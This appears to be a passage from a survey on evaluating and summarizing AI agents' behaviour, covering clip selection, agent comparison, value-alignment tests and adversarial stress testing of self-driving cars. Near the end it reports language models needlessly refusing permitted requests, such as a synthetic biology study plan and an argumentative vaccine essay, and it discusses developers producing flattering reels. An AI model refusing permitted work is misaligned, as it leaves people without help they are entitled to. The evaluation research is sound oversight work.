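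Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched clips of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents each time they chose the better agent, which gave them a reason to judge carefully.

In the first experiment, 40 people made these choices using HIGHLIGHTS clips, randomly chosen clips and the first five clips of the agent's play. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the first five. For instance, if people were right 60% of the time with random clips, they would be right 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

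The first five clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest choice. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early in the game, and one participant predicted that these risks would end its game first. People who watch an agent from the beginning until time runs out see only how it starts, so this way of choosing states isn't neutral.

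A second experiment, with 48 people, tested the version of HIGHLIGHTS that enforces variety. Compared with basic HIGHLIGHTS, this version multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 4.2 for the two agents that were hardest to tell apart, trained for 200 and 400 games, but made no significant difference for the other pairs. People's explanations suggest that it helped because the weaker agent's varied reel included a clip of a ghost catching it, while the stronger agent's reel showed it eating ghosts.

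People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS helped people choose between the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, but it did not make them more confident than random clips did. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers thought a short reel was enough because they did not know what it left out.

In both experiments, the question was which of two agents was better. A city deciding whether to allow one delivery robot has a harder task, because it must judge whether the robot is good enough, and clips of difficult moments could make a safe robot look worse than it is.

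### Other reasons to show a moment

Action values are only one basis for choosing clips. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tried several others:

- Frequency: states the agent visits very often or very rarely.
- Certainty: states where it almost always takes the same action, or where it spreads its choices over many.
- High and low points: states whose estimated value is at least as high, or at least as low, as that of every state that can follow.
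- Sequences: the agent's likely path from a low point to a high point.

Sequeira and Gervasio tested these on Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a road and then jump across a river on logs. One of the three agents played well. Another saw cars from so far away that it spent too long on the road. The third had received such a large penalty in training for dying in the river that it avoided the water and never finished a level. They recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of eleven kinds of reel, with the three agents side by side, and rated whether each agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

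Sequeira and Gervasio then compared the pattern of ratings across the three agents with the levels each agent had reached and the lives it had lost. In the table, 0 means the patterns matched and 1 means they differed as much as possible.

| Clips in the reel | Mismatch on reaching advanced levels | Mismatch on needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Four common states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Four rare states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
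| Two common, two rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Four high points | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Four low points | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Two high, two low | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from low to high | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The exact numbers depend on how the researchers rescaled the ratings and scores, but the large differences are informative. People who saw common states judged very well which agents could get far but very poorly which needed help, while rare states had the opposite effect. People who saw a reel with two of each did well on both questions. Low points alone made all the agents look like failures. Combining all six kinds did not help either, perhaps because viewers could not tell why each clip was there and half of the clips showed rare or uncertain situations.

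The single sequence lasted at most about 20 seconds, roughly as long as four short clips, and people were slightly more confident after watching it than after any other reel. It showed how the agent got out of difficulty, which four separate moments may not. But a marketing department would also choose one good sequence, so viewers would need to know that a program had picked this one by a fixed rule.

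### Clips or a written summary

A developer could also replace the clips with a written description of the agent's behaviour. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) built a program that turns an agent's observations and actions into text and has a language model summarise that text. They compared the summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of agents that had to find a key and unlock a door in a simple grid world. One could see well and usually succeeded, one was short-sighted and one moved at random.

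The 192 people in the analysis first watched two minutes of one agent's play and then rated both kinds of summary; 75.5% preferred the text. In a separate task, each person saw one kind of summary and had to pick out the agent it described from three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. People who saw text were significantly more confident about identifying the short-sighted agent, but not significantly more accurate (p = 0.39), according to the statistics in an earlier version of the paper, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025).

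Text has an advantage over clips because a writer can describe a pattern that no single clip shows. One summary described how the short-sighted agent moved forward until it met an obstacle, then followed the wall on its right. A viewer might have to watch many clips to notice this. A summary can also include statistics, such as how many steps the agent usually takes.

But a reader who sees only the text has to trust whoever wrote it. When experts checked the program's summaries, they accepted about 84% of the points, counting partial matches as half. They all rejected one claim, that an agent frequently checked for walls nearby. The program used GPT-4 Turbo, which was already old when the paper came out, so a newer model might make fewer mistakes. In the earlier version, Admoni and colleagues suggested pairing each pattern in the text with clips that demonstrate it. Readers could then check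 the claim against the agent's behaviour, though a single supporting clip would not show how often the pattern holds.

### When the agent's estimates are wrong

An agent's estimates may be wrong in the states where it fails. Suppose that at the rare crossing, the delivery robot's action values are 10 each for waiting and going forward, and 9 each for reversing and turning. It is then as likely to run the red light as to wait. The four values are the same as on the empty pavement, so every rule in the table gives both states the same score. The wrong estimates that lead the robot to run the red light also lead the program to leave the crossing out of the reel.

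A confident mistake is easier to catch. If the robot's values were 10 for going forward and −20 for waiting, the gap between the best and worst values would be 30, and the crossing would probably appear near the top of the list, where viewers would see the robot drive into traffic. Selection by action values therefore exposes agents that are sure of the wrong action more reliably than agents that have not learned that a situation is dangerous.

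Amir and Amir acknowledge that low-quality agents might not recognise the states that people consider important. The method is therefore weakest for the agents that most need checking.

One answer is that viewers can notice what is missing. Someone who sees ten critical states and no red light could conclude that the robot doesn't know red lights matter. Huang and colleagues rely on this, but they admit that it is hard for viewers, who have to know the task and guess what else the agent would treat as critical. The missing state in their Pong study had no significant effect on trust, and Enke's participants often ignored numbers that they knew a computer had hidden. An absence from a short reel is also hard to interpret, because the program may have left out red lights only for lack of room. Publishing the score of every common type of situation would help, because viewers could then look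 up red lights.

Using another agent's estimates may work better. Amir and Amir suggest combining importance scores from several agents. If a second robot has learned that going forward at the rare crossing is worth −20, its estimates will put the crossing in the reel, and viewers will see what the first robot does there. This fails if both robots learned from the same data and have the same gap.

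A program could also ignore action values and select rare states, as Sequeira and Gervasio did. It might then select the bad crossing, but only if its description of the state distinguishes that crossing from ordinary ones. It might also select many harmless rare states, such as a pavement covered in confetti.

Viewers may also see the opposite case, where an agent has an excellent record but its critical states make no sense. Huang and colleagues leave open whether people should trust such an agent, but they suspect not, because it probably won't cope with some situations outside its training. The argument for trusting it is that the record measures what people care about, while the estimates are only a by-product of training. This argument is strongest when the agent will work in the same conditions where it earned its record.

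### Situations the agent never met

HIGHLIGHTS can only pick states that the agent reaches in the games it runs, however high other states would score. Huang and colleagues picked their critical driving states from 10,000 time steps. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 100,000 steps on average, independently each time, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in 10,000 steps.

Sometimes an agent's own behaviour keeps it out of the situations it handles badly. The Frogger agent with the large penalty for drowning never died in the river in 2,000 test games, because it stopped at the bank and either ran out of time or got hit by a car. Its difficulty was jumping onto logs, but no kind of reel made this clear, and viewers thought the agent needed practice everywhere.

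A developer can partly get around this by scoring states that the agent hasn't reached. The rules of Huang and colleagues need only the output of the policy or the action-value function, so the developer could describe thousands of imaginary crossings and calculate a score for each. But an agent's estimates are likely to be least reliable in situations unlike any it has experienced.

In *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Bannay instead train a second policy to control the environment, either against the agent or in its favour, and use it to find approximate worst-case and best-case scenarios. A hostile environment could steer the delivery robot towards bad crossings that it would seldom meet by chance.

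### Who chooses the settings

Even when a program selects the clips, a person still has to choose the rule, the threshold and the number of clips. In the table of invented values, the kerb and the half-crossed road both count as critical if the threshold for best minus average is 7, but the road doesn't if the threshold is 7.8. Amir and Amir showed five clips per agent, and Huang and colleagues showed ten states per policy, but neither number follows from the theory. Sequeira and Gervasio's results show that the choice of criterion can change which agents people think need help.

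A developer could cherry-pick by trying several settings and publishing the most flattering reel, but would have far fewer options than when picking clips by hand. Four rules and five thresholds give at most 20 reels, whereas there are more than 10^81 ways to choose 20 clips from an archive of 100,000. If the developer announces the settings before running the program, they can't choose among even those 20 reels. An outsider with access to the agent and the archive can then repeat the selection and check that it gives the same clips.

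Amir and Amir expect different summaries to work for different purposes. Someone comparing two agents, for example, may learn more from states where the agents act differently. Amir and Amir also suggest that a developer could set a standard, such as covering every major type of situation, and look for the shortest reel that meets it, instead of fixing the number of clips.

Viewers also need to know how often the situations in a reel come up. Amir and Amir found that people sometimes justified their choice of agent by a single event, and they recommend telling viewers how likely each state is. If an assessor knows how common critical states are, sampling only those states can be an efficient statistical test. Suppose they make up 2% of the delivery robot's situations, and the assessor draws 300 of them at random and sees no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate in critical states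 is then 1%, so failures in those states affect at most about one in 5,000 of all situations. If the assessor drew from all situations instead, it would take about 15,000 clips without a failure to get an equally low bound.

For this test, the assessor has to draw at random from all the critical states, because the highest-scoring ones, which HIGHLIGHTS selects, may be unusually hard or unusually well practised. The bound covers only failures in states that are critical by the agent's own estimates, so it excludes the invented robot's failures at the rare crossing.

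## Choosing states that tell one agent from another

A reel based on an agent's own estimates may leave out the states the agent misjudges. A program can instead choose states by how well they separate two hypotheses about the agent. Suppose a city is unsure whether a delivery robot runs the faulty software, which rolls out against the red light half the time at the rare crossing, or a corrected version, which always waits there. The city learns nothing from clips of empty pavement, because both versions behave the same way there. At the rare crossing, one clip of the robot rolling out shows that it runs the faulty software, and each clip of it waiting doubles the odds that it runs the corrected version. If the city starts with even odds, it can be 99.9% sure of the corrected version after ten clips of waiting.

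This city already knows in which states the two versions differ. Usually nobody knows, so a program has to find those states by comparing the agent with something else.

### Where two agents part ways

HIGHLIGHTS makes a separate reel for each agent from the moments with the largest gaps between that agent's action values. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, explain why this is a poor way to compare two fairly good agents. Both agents will probably have their largest gaps at the same moments, such as reaching the goal or escaping a car, and take the same correct action in them. Their reels then look alike even if one agent is much better elsewhere. If the reels show different moments, viewers can't see how the other agent would have handled each one.

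Amitai and Amir's program, DISAGREEMENTS, runs one agent and checks in every state what a second agent would do. Where their actions differ, the program lets the second agent continue on its own for a few steps and saves the result. It then returns the second agent to the state where they differed and continues running the first. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the first agent's actions determine which states come up.

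This can produce far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the program ranks them. It rescales each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1, and values a state by adding the two agents' estimates of it. The importance of a disagreement is

|V(leader's last state) − V(other agent's last state)|,

where V is that sum and both agents have taken the same number of steps since they parted. Amitai and Amir compare the last states because two agents can each rate the other's action as poor and still end up in the same place, as when two cars overtake on different sides.

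The table shows invented ratings for two delivery robots, A and B.

| Disagreement | Where A ends up (A's rating + B's rating) | Where B ends up (A's rating + B's rating) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a pram on the left or the right | 0.8 + 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 | 0 |
| A crosses on red, B waits | 0.8 + 0.1 | 0.8 + 0.8 | 0.7 |
| A cuts through a crowd, B goes round | 0.9 + 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.9 | 0 |

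The rule works well at the red light, where Robot A's estimates show no danger but Robot B's do. That difference is enough to put the crossing in the reel. The rule works badly for the crowd, because each robot rates its own result highly and the two ratings cancel out. Amitai and Amir give the example of buyers who differ over how much safety a self-driving car should give up for speed. The rule could leave out the moments those buyers want to compare.

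The program also makes both agents always take the action they rate highest. If the faulty delivery robot rates waiting and rolling out equally, a fixed rule has to break the tie. If that rule favours waiting, the robot will wait every time and the fault won't appear.

Amitai and Amir tested the reels on 74 people, using three agents that played Frogger. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, one with limited vision 55,000, and one with half the training 50,000. Each person saw either HIGHLIGHTS or disagreement reels for all three pairs of agents and earned ten cents for each pair in which they identified the better agent.

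People who saw the disagreement reels chose correctly significantly more often for every pair. Their success rate was about 49 percentage points higher for each pair that included the best agent, and 24 points higher for the other pair. These figures come from the rank-biserial correlations that Amitai and Amir reported, which equal the difference between the two groups' success rates when answers are either right or wrong. Some viewers of the HIGHLIGHTS reels thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs. People who chose correctly were not significantly more confident with either kind of reel.

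Better states may not explain the whole advantage. The disagreement videos showed both agents on the same screen in slow motion, while the HIGHLIGHTS group watched a separate video of each agent. Showing both agents' continuations from the states HIGHLIGHTS picks would separate the effect of the states from the effect of the presentation. In a second study, with agents driving on a highway, Amitai and Amir tested how well the reels conveyed differences in behaviour. The disagreement reels did no worse than HIGHLIGHTS, but they had no advantage as clear as in the first study.

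### Prompts that divide language models

*Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to language models. From a pool of 30,000 prompts on a subject, its program picks the ten on which two models' answers are least similar in meaning, while avoiding prompts that resemble those already chosen. People then say which answer is better or call a tie. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) extends the method to reward models, which score other models' outputs, and traces the method back to earlier work on image-quality measures.

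Feng and colleagues had 13 postgraduates judge the answers. For seven models doing mathematics, ten prompts per pair of models gave the same ranking as accuracy on a benchmark of about 8,000 questions, except that the two weakest models swapped places. With random prompts instead, the second-best model ranked fifth.

This method suits mathematics because when two solutions are very different, one is often wrong, whereas two good short stories may have nothing in common. On writing tasks, the program mostly picked open-ended requests, and the judges tended to prefer longer answers.

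Feng and colleagues point out that a tie gives little information about which model is better, whether both answers are good or both are bad. But someone deciding whether to use either model would want to know which prompts both answered badly.

### Two questions that rule out the wrong preferences

A person with clear values can compare an agent with those values without needing a second agent. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out to design the shortest possible "driver's test" that any robot could take. They count a robot as aligned if its behaviour is optimal under the person's reward function.

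They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w their weights. Let Φ(ξ) be the total of each feature along a trajectory ξ, with later ones counting for less. A robot with weights w′ that prefers trajectory B to trajectory A must satisfy

w′ · (Φ(B) − Φ(A)) > 0.

With two features, every possible robot is a point on a plane, and each answer eliminates the points on one side of a line through the origin. The test needs enough questions to eliminate every robot that might behave wrongly.

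Suppose the features are the number of red lights a robot runs and the minutes it takes, and a person gives them weights of −10 and −1. In the robot's town, red lights last one, two or three minutes, and some routes are longer than others. The person wants the robot to wait at every red light and otherwise take the fastest route. If the robot's own weights are r for a red light and m for a minute, it will wait out a three-minute light if 3m > r and avoid a needless detour if m < 0. Together, these conditions imply that it will also wait at the shorter lights. Two questions therefore cover every light and detour in town:

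1. Wait three minutes for green, or cross now on red?
2. Take a clear route of ten minutes, or a clear one of 15?

| Robot's weights (red light, minute) | First answer | Second answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10, −1 | Wait | 10 minutes | Pass |
| −4, −1 | Wait | 10 minutes | Pass |
| −2, −1 | Cross | 10 minutes | Fail |
| −10, +1 | Wait | 15 minutes | Fail |
| 0, 0 | No preference | No preference | Fail |

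The robot with weights of −4 and −1 passes although its weights differ from the person's, because it would do the same things in this town. The robot with zero weights fails because any behaviour would be optimal for it. Brown and colleagues give a similar example in which a robot must reach a goal on an island without entering the water. Two questions are again enough.

The guarantee depends on the robot choosing whatever maximises its reward, on its answers reflecting that same reward, and on the reward being a weighted sum of features that the tester also uses. Brown and colleagues consider the shared features their biggest assumption, though the features can be complicated, such as the outputs of a neural network. If the invented delivery robot has the right weights but its camera misses the red light at the rare crossing, it could answer both questions correctly and still roll out there.

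The result also applies only to the environment the tester had in mind. If the town installs a five-minute light, the robot with weights of −4 and −1 will run it, because the penalty for waiting five minutes is larger than the penalty for running a red light. The person would still want it to wait. Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments can be enough to cover every environment with the same states and reward function. But the tester has to be able to build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it, which is hardly possible with a real street.

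Many testers can only watch what a robot does. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is then impossible, because a robot that acts correctly in a state might act differently the next time. They compared three ways of choosing states for an approximate test. One picks critical states using the tester's values instead of the robot's, so a gap in the robot's estimates can't keep a state out of the test. In simulated mazes, this method needed many more questions than the others because it kept testing the same preference. The most accurate of the three was SCOT, an algorithm that looks for the smallest set of trajectories from which a learner could work out the reward.

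Because most people can't write down their values as weights, Brown and colleagues also built tests from choices between pairs of trajectories in a driving simulator. With a simulated person making the choices, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one used only six questions. A first trial with real people's choices produced a test that was right 72% of the time.

### Clips for the way a viewer reasons

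Clips that let a perfect reasoner rule out every wrong reward may not be enough for a person, who may predict the agent's actions from similar states instead of inferring its goal. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* built summaries for both kinds of viewer, using SCOT for those who infer goals (inverse reinforcement learning). For those who rely on similar states (imitation learning), it repeatedly added the state that would most reduce a simulated viewer's prediction errors.

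On the questions later put to people, simulated viewers predicted 67% to 100% of the agent's actions when the summary assumed the right way of reasoning for them, but only 11% to 33% when it assumed the wrong one.

In the human study, 147 people each saw one summary and predicted nine further actions. Some watched an agent prescribe drugs on the basis of six blood measurements, with the names disguised so that prior knowledge wouldn't help. Others watched an agent move across a grid of coloured tiles.

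| Task | Correct with similarity summary | Correct with goal summary | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing drugs | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the drug task, 78% of people described reasoning by similarity and only one person described inferring a goal, so the similarity summary's advantage makes sense. In the grid task, 27% (20 people) described inferring a goal, 15% (11 people) described going by similarity, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. Those who inferred a goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who went by similarity. But the people who inferred a goal did no better with the goal summary than with the similarity summary. How people reasoned seems to have mattered more in this task than which clips they saw, although both groups were small.

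A program's assumptions about which features viewers notice can also be wrong. Some people thought the grid agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said its behaviour depended only on colour. Likewise, a viewer who sees a delivery robot wait at three kerbs, each with a pedestrian nearby, may conclude that it waits for pedestrians when it is waiting for the light.

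Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein choose clips based on what the viewer already believes. Their short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) models the viewer as holding a probability distribution over the agent's possible rewards and updating it by Bayes' rule. The program scores each action by dividing the action's probability under the true reward by its average probability under the rewards the viewer considers plausible. If the robot waits at a light with probability 0.9 and the viewer expects it to wait with probability 0.3, a clip of it waiting scores 3. A clip of the robot doing what the viewer expects scores about 1. The program then looks for the sequence of actions with the highest total score.

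In a simulated grid with three goals, this brought the viewer's beliefs closer to the true rewards, but Choudhury and colleagues have not yet tested it on people. The program needs a good estimate of what the viewer believes. If it wrongly estimates that a resident trusts the robot at red lights, it will choose clips of other situations. A developer could also replace the true reward with a more flattering one and pick real clips that lead viewers towards it.

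### Comparing an agent with a planner

A robot may fail to deliver a parcel because its policy is flawed or because a van has blocked every route. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a program that distinguishes these cases. Differential testing means giving two systems the same input and comparing what they do. AIProbe generates varied environments and tasks, and compares the agent with a planner that searches for any safe sequence of actions leading to the goal. When the agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the planner succeeded, and to the environment if the planner found no solution. It needs a simulator but no access to the agent's policy or estimates.

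Mehta and colleagues tested AIProbe on five simulated tasks, with 10,000 test cases in each run, and compared it with two programs that search for failures without a comparison agent. The table gives the average number of distinct failures, then AIProbe's separate count of impossible tasks and agent errors.

| Task | Better of the two other programs | AIProbe | Impossible tasks | Agent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
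| Avoiding an aircraft collision | 17 | 54 | 25 | 263 |
| Three agents sharing out landmarks | 85 | 139 | 48 | 98 |
| Two-legged walking | 658 | 7,880 | – | – |
| Flappy Bird | 3,125 | 7,277 | 933 | 268 |
| Crossing a grid with lava | 213,585 | 6,776 | 6,815 | 0 |

AIProbe found more distinct failures in four of the five tasks. The large number for lava in the other column came from a program that ran for 12 hours per starting point and tested far more than 10,000 cases. But you can't learn much about the agent by counting failures. In the lava task, the agent made no errors, and every failure AIProbe found was in a grid with no safe path. The aircraft figures are also inconsistent, since 263 agent errors can't come from 54 failures.

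For the walking task, AIProbe could count failures but not explain them, because its planner needs a simulator that always responds to an action the same way. In Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 cases.

Mehta and colleagues also tested agents with deliberate defects. When the three cooperating agents could no longer observe each other's positions, their errors rose from 98 to about 4,700. But in the aircraft task, the defective agents made fewer errors than the original, because they flew faster and so avoided collisions.

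The planner can be an unfair standard. It can try a sequence of actions in the simulator and go back if it ends badly, while a delivery robot has to act before it can detect whether a car will come round the corner. AIProbe may therefore count a failure against an agent when nobody could have found the solution without hindsight. The comparison can also be too lenient, because it checks only whether the agent completes the task safely. A robot that takes three times as long as necessary would pass.

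### Who picks the comparison agent

The choice of planner alone can change the verdict. Mehta and colleagues ran their own planner and a simpler one on the same Flappy Bird cases, with 30 minutes for each case. Their planner classified 817 cases as impossible, and the simpler one classified 20. The simpler planner ran out of time on most of the rest, so a tester using it would have much less evidence that the agent was not to blame.

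Comparing two agents doesn't reveal a fault they share. If a company compares its delivery robot with last year's model, and both would roll out at the rare crossing, the program will never record a disagreement there, however many runs it makes. The comparison still helps the company's engineers see what the update changed, but a city official who saw only the resulting reel could easily mistake it for a survey of the robot's weaknesses.

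Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, show how much this choice matters for language models. They generated more than 410,000 requests that force a model to favour one value over another, scored the answers of 12 models from 0 to 6 on each value, and looked for requests where the scores varied widely. With near-duplicates removed, the five OpenAI models disagreed strongly on 26,295 requests, and Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet on 9,245. Comparing the two Claude models exposed many needless refusals, including one of a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute these refusals mainly to a safety filter on Opus, so comparing two models with the same filter could have missed them.

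Disagreement between models helped find requests that led them to break rules. Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge whether the five OpenAI models' answers complied with OpenAI's published rules. The judges found a problem with all five answers for 1.1% of random requests and 5.1% of requests on which the models strongly disagreed. But they also found cases where all five models agreed and broke the rules. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the rules required them to present any point of view on request. People may well think the refusal was right and the rules were wrong, but a search for disagreement among these five models would have missed the case.

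A developer could make a robot look better by comparing it with a weak rival. If the rival often drives into flower beds, the most important disagreements will mostly be moments when the developer's robot looks good. The reel will favor the robot even if the rule for ranking disagreements is entirely fair and published in advance.

A city could reduce this problem by choosing the comparison agent itself, preferably one that another company trained on different data. The other agent doesn't have to be better overall. If it handles the rare crossing correctly, viewers get to see the robot's fault, and they lose only a little time on an unhelpful clip when it is wrong and the robot is right.

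## Searching automatically for failures

A program that compares two agents will miss any fault they share. A program that searches for failures can test a single agent. It needs a way to recognise that a run has gone wrong, such as detecting a collision, and some control over the situation, for example the traffic, the lighting, the position of a parked van or the behaviour of other drivers.

Almost any agent fails if the situation is bad enough, so many searches also account for how likely each situation is. A simple objective multiplies how often a situation comes up by the chance that the agent fails in it. The table applies this to the invented delivery robot and adds a freak accident that no robot could escape.

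| Situation | How often it comes up | Chance of failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pavement | Nearly always | 0 | 0 |
| Rare crossing | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| A lorry sheds its load onto the robot | 1 in 10 million | Certain | 1 in 10 million |

A search based only on the chance of failure would choose the lorry, but the product is 5,000 times as high for the rare crossing, which is the fault people can address.

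The program searches in a loop. It proposes a situation, runs the agent in it (usually in a simulator), scores the result and uses the score to choose the next situation. It may stop at the first failure, after a fixed number of runs, or once it can estimate the failure rate precisely enough. The output is then a single failure, a collection of failures or a failure rate, respectively.

### Failures that random tests miss

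Some early work was on aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) presents a program that uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely path to a failure. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a near miss that requires two independent one-in-100 events is a better find than one that requires three. The researchers tried the program on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, and reported several categories of near mid-air collisions to the team building it. Their results became part of the safety case for certifying the system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered more likely failures than the earlier tree search, and more efficiently.

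Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how much random testing can miss. They trained simulated humanoids to stay standing from a range of starting positions. The median humanoid fell once in 110,000 attempts, so random testing would need over 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding a fall, which is more attempts than the humanoid's training took.

Their search program needed 33 attempts to find a fall. It had learned to predict falls from earlier versions of the same humanoid, which fell more often but in related ways. The program drew a batch of random starting positions, ran the humanoid from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated the process until the humanoid fell. For a simulated car, the search cut the median number of attempts to find a crash from 1,000 to 5.

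Random tests were also a poor way to choose between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid with random tests, 36 never fell, so those 36 could not be ranked. Choosing with the search-based comparison led to a version that was more than three times as reliable.

### Recovering the true failure rate

A search puts the agent in difficult situations far more often than it would meet them in ordinary use, so the raw share of failures is too high. If the tester knows how much more often, they can correct for it with importance weights:

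estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) × Cᵢ, where W(x) = P(x) / q(x).

Here n is the number of runs, and Cᵢ is 1 if run i ended in failure and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the probability of situation x in ordinary use, and q(x) is its probability in the search.

Suppose an assessor runs the delivery robot 100 times, putting it at the rare crossing half the time, and it fails in 25 runs. A viewer who watches all the clips sees a 25% failure rate. But the crossing accounts for 0.1% of ordinary situations and 50% of the test, so each failure is weighted by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.002/100, or 0.05%, which matches the robot's true rate of one in 2,000.

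This estimate has a standard error of about 17% of its value. Random testing would take about 67,000 runs to estimate the rate as precisely.

The formula is right on average only if the search has some chance of trying every situation in which the agent can fail. Even then, the assessor runs only one test, and its estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the robot has another, undiscovered fault that makes it fail every time in a kind of situation that comes up in one in 2,000 runs. Its true failure rate is then 0.1%. The 50 runs away from the crossing have only about a 2.5% chance of including that situation. If they miss it, the estimate stays at about 0.05%, half the true rate. If they hit it once, that single failure has a weight of about 2 and pushes the estimate above 2%.

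An assessor who was certain that the crossing was the only problem would test nothing else, because that would give the most precise estimate. The other 50 runs give only weak protection if the assessor is wrong. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method will often underestimate the failure rate if its predictions miss some dangerous situations. They suggest also running random tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and using the estimate from those tests if they produce several failures.

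### A crash every 300 drives

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used importance weights to test self-driving cars. They built simulated traffic from records of human driving and trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should make a dangerous move. Nearly every moment of driving is harmless and gives the network no information about crashes, so they removed those moments from the training data. In their basic highway test, this left about 0.2% of the data.

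Each run in that test was a 400-metre drive. The tested car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic and about once in 310 drives in the hostile traffic, so each crash in hostile traffic counts, on average, as about one 20,000th of a crash. With these weights applied, the crash rates in hostile traffic matched those in ordinary traffic, both overall and for each type of crash, within the precision of the test. Estimating the overall rate to within 30% took about 91,000 drives in hostile traffic, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic.

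Causing more crashes did not always improve the test. One method of training the network produced more and more crashes but led to an underestimate of the crash rate. That method may have concentrated on some kinds of crash and neglected others, as the assessor neglects the delivery robot's unknown fault.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks, with a computer supplying virtual traffic around it. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic.

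Several of these researchers have since developed the method into a test for outside assessors. An importance weight is only as accurate as P(x), so the simulated traffic must match real traffic in how often crashes happen as well as in how it normally flows. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make each simulated driver occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and adjust how often this happens until the types of crash match real records. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan.

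Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, ran Autoware for about 3,500 simulated laps of a test town and estimated 3.0 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They note that Autoware may not match commercial systems.

The 3.0 is an estimate of how often Autoware would crash in ordinary traffic, whereas the 3.2 crashes per 1,000 drives in the hostile traffic of 2023 is a raw count from a search. That count differs from the ordinary crash rate of the car in that search by a factor of 20,000.

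The search also found a bug that a fixed list of tests would probably have missed. At a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around an entering car and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. Liu and colleagues reported the bug to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

They also ran a more conventional test of 14 driving skills, and Autoware passed six. It never hit a pedestrian at a marked crossing, but it hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases where they crossed elsewhere. The researchers deliberately chose more of the difficult cases and did not weight these results, so the 79% is not the chance that Autoware would hit a jaywalker in ordinary traffic.

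### How natural the danger looks

Programs that search for crashes with too few constraints can produce unrealistic ones. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier methods that cause a collision by making another car spin on the spot or take a turn that no real car could make. Their program, SAGE, starts with a recorded drive and changes the path of one other car.

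SAGE treats the road layout as a precondition. In training, a path that obeys the map always beats one that leaves the road or crosses a solid line, however dangerous the illegal path would be. SAGE ranks the remaining paths by

μ × (danger to the tested car) − (1 − μ) × (unnatural motion),

where the user picks μ between 0 and 1. To avoid retraining for each setting, Nie and colleagues trained one model that favours danger and another that favours realism, and SAGE blends their parameters in the proportion the user wants.

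They tried three settings against two kinds of car. One repeated its recorded path, and the other could react, using a driver trained by reinforcement learning.

| Emphasis on danger | Crashes with the replayed car | Crashes with the trained driver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 11% |
| Half | 50% | 14% |
| Full | 76% | 28% |

The trained driver is the same in every row, so a viewer can't interpret a crash rate of 28% without knowing the setting. The replayed car can't brake or swerve, so its crashes show little about how a real driving system would behave.

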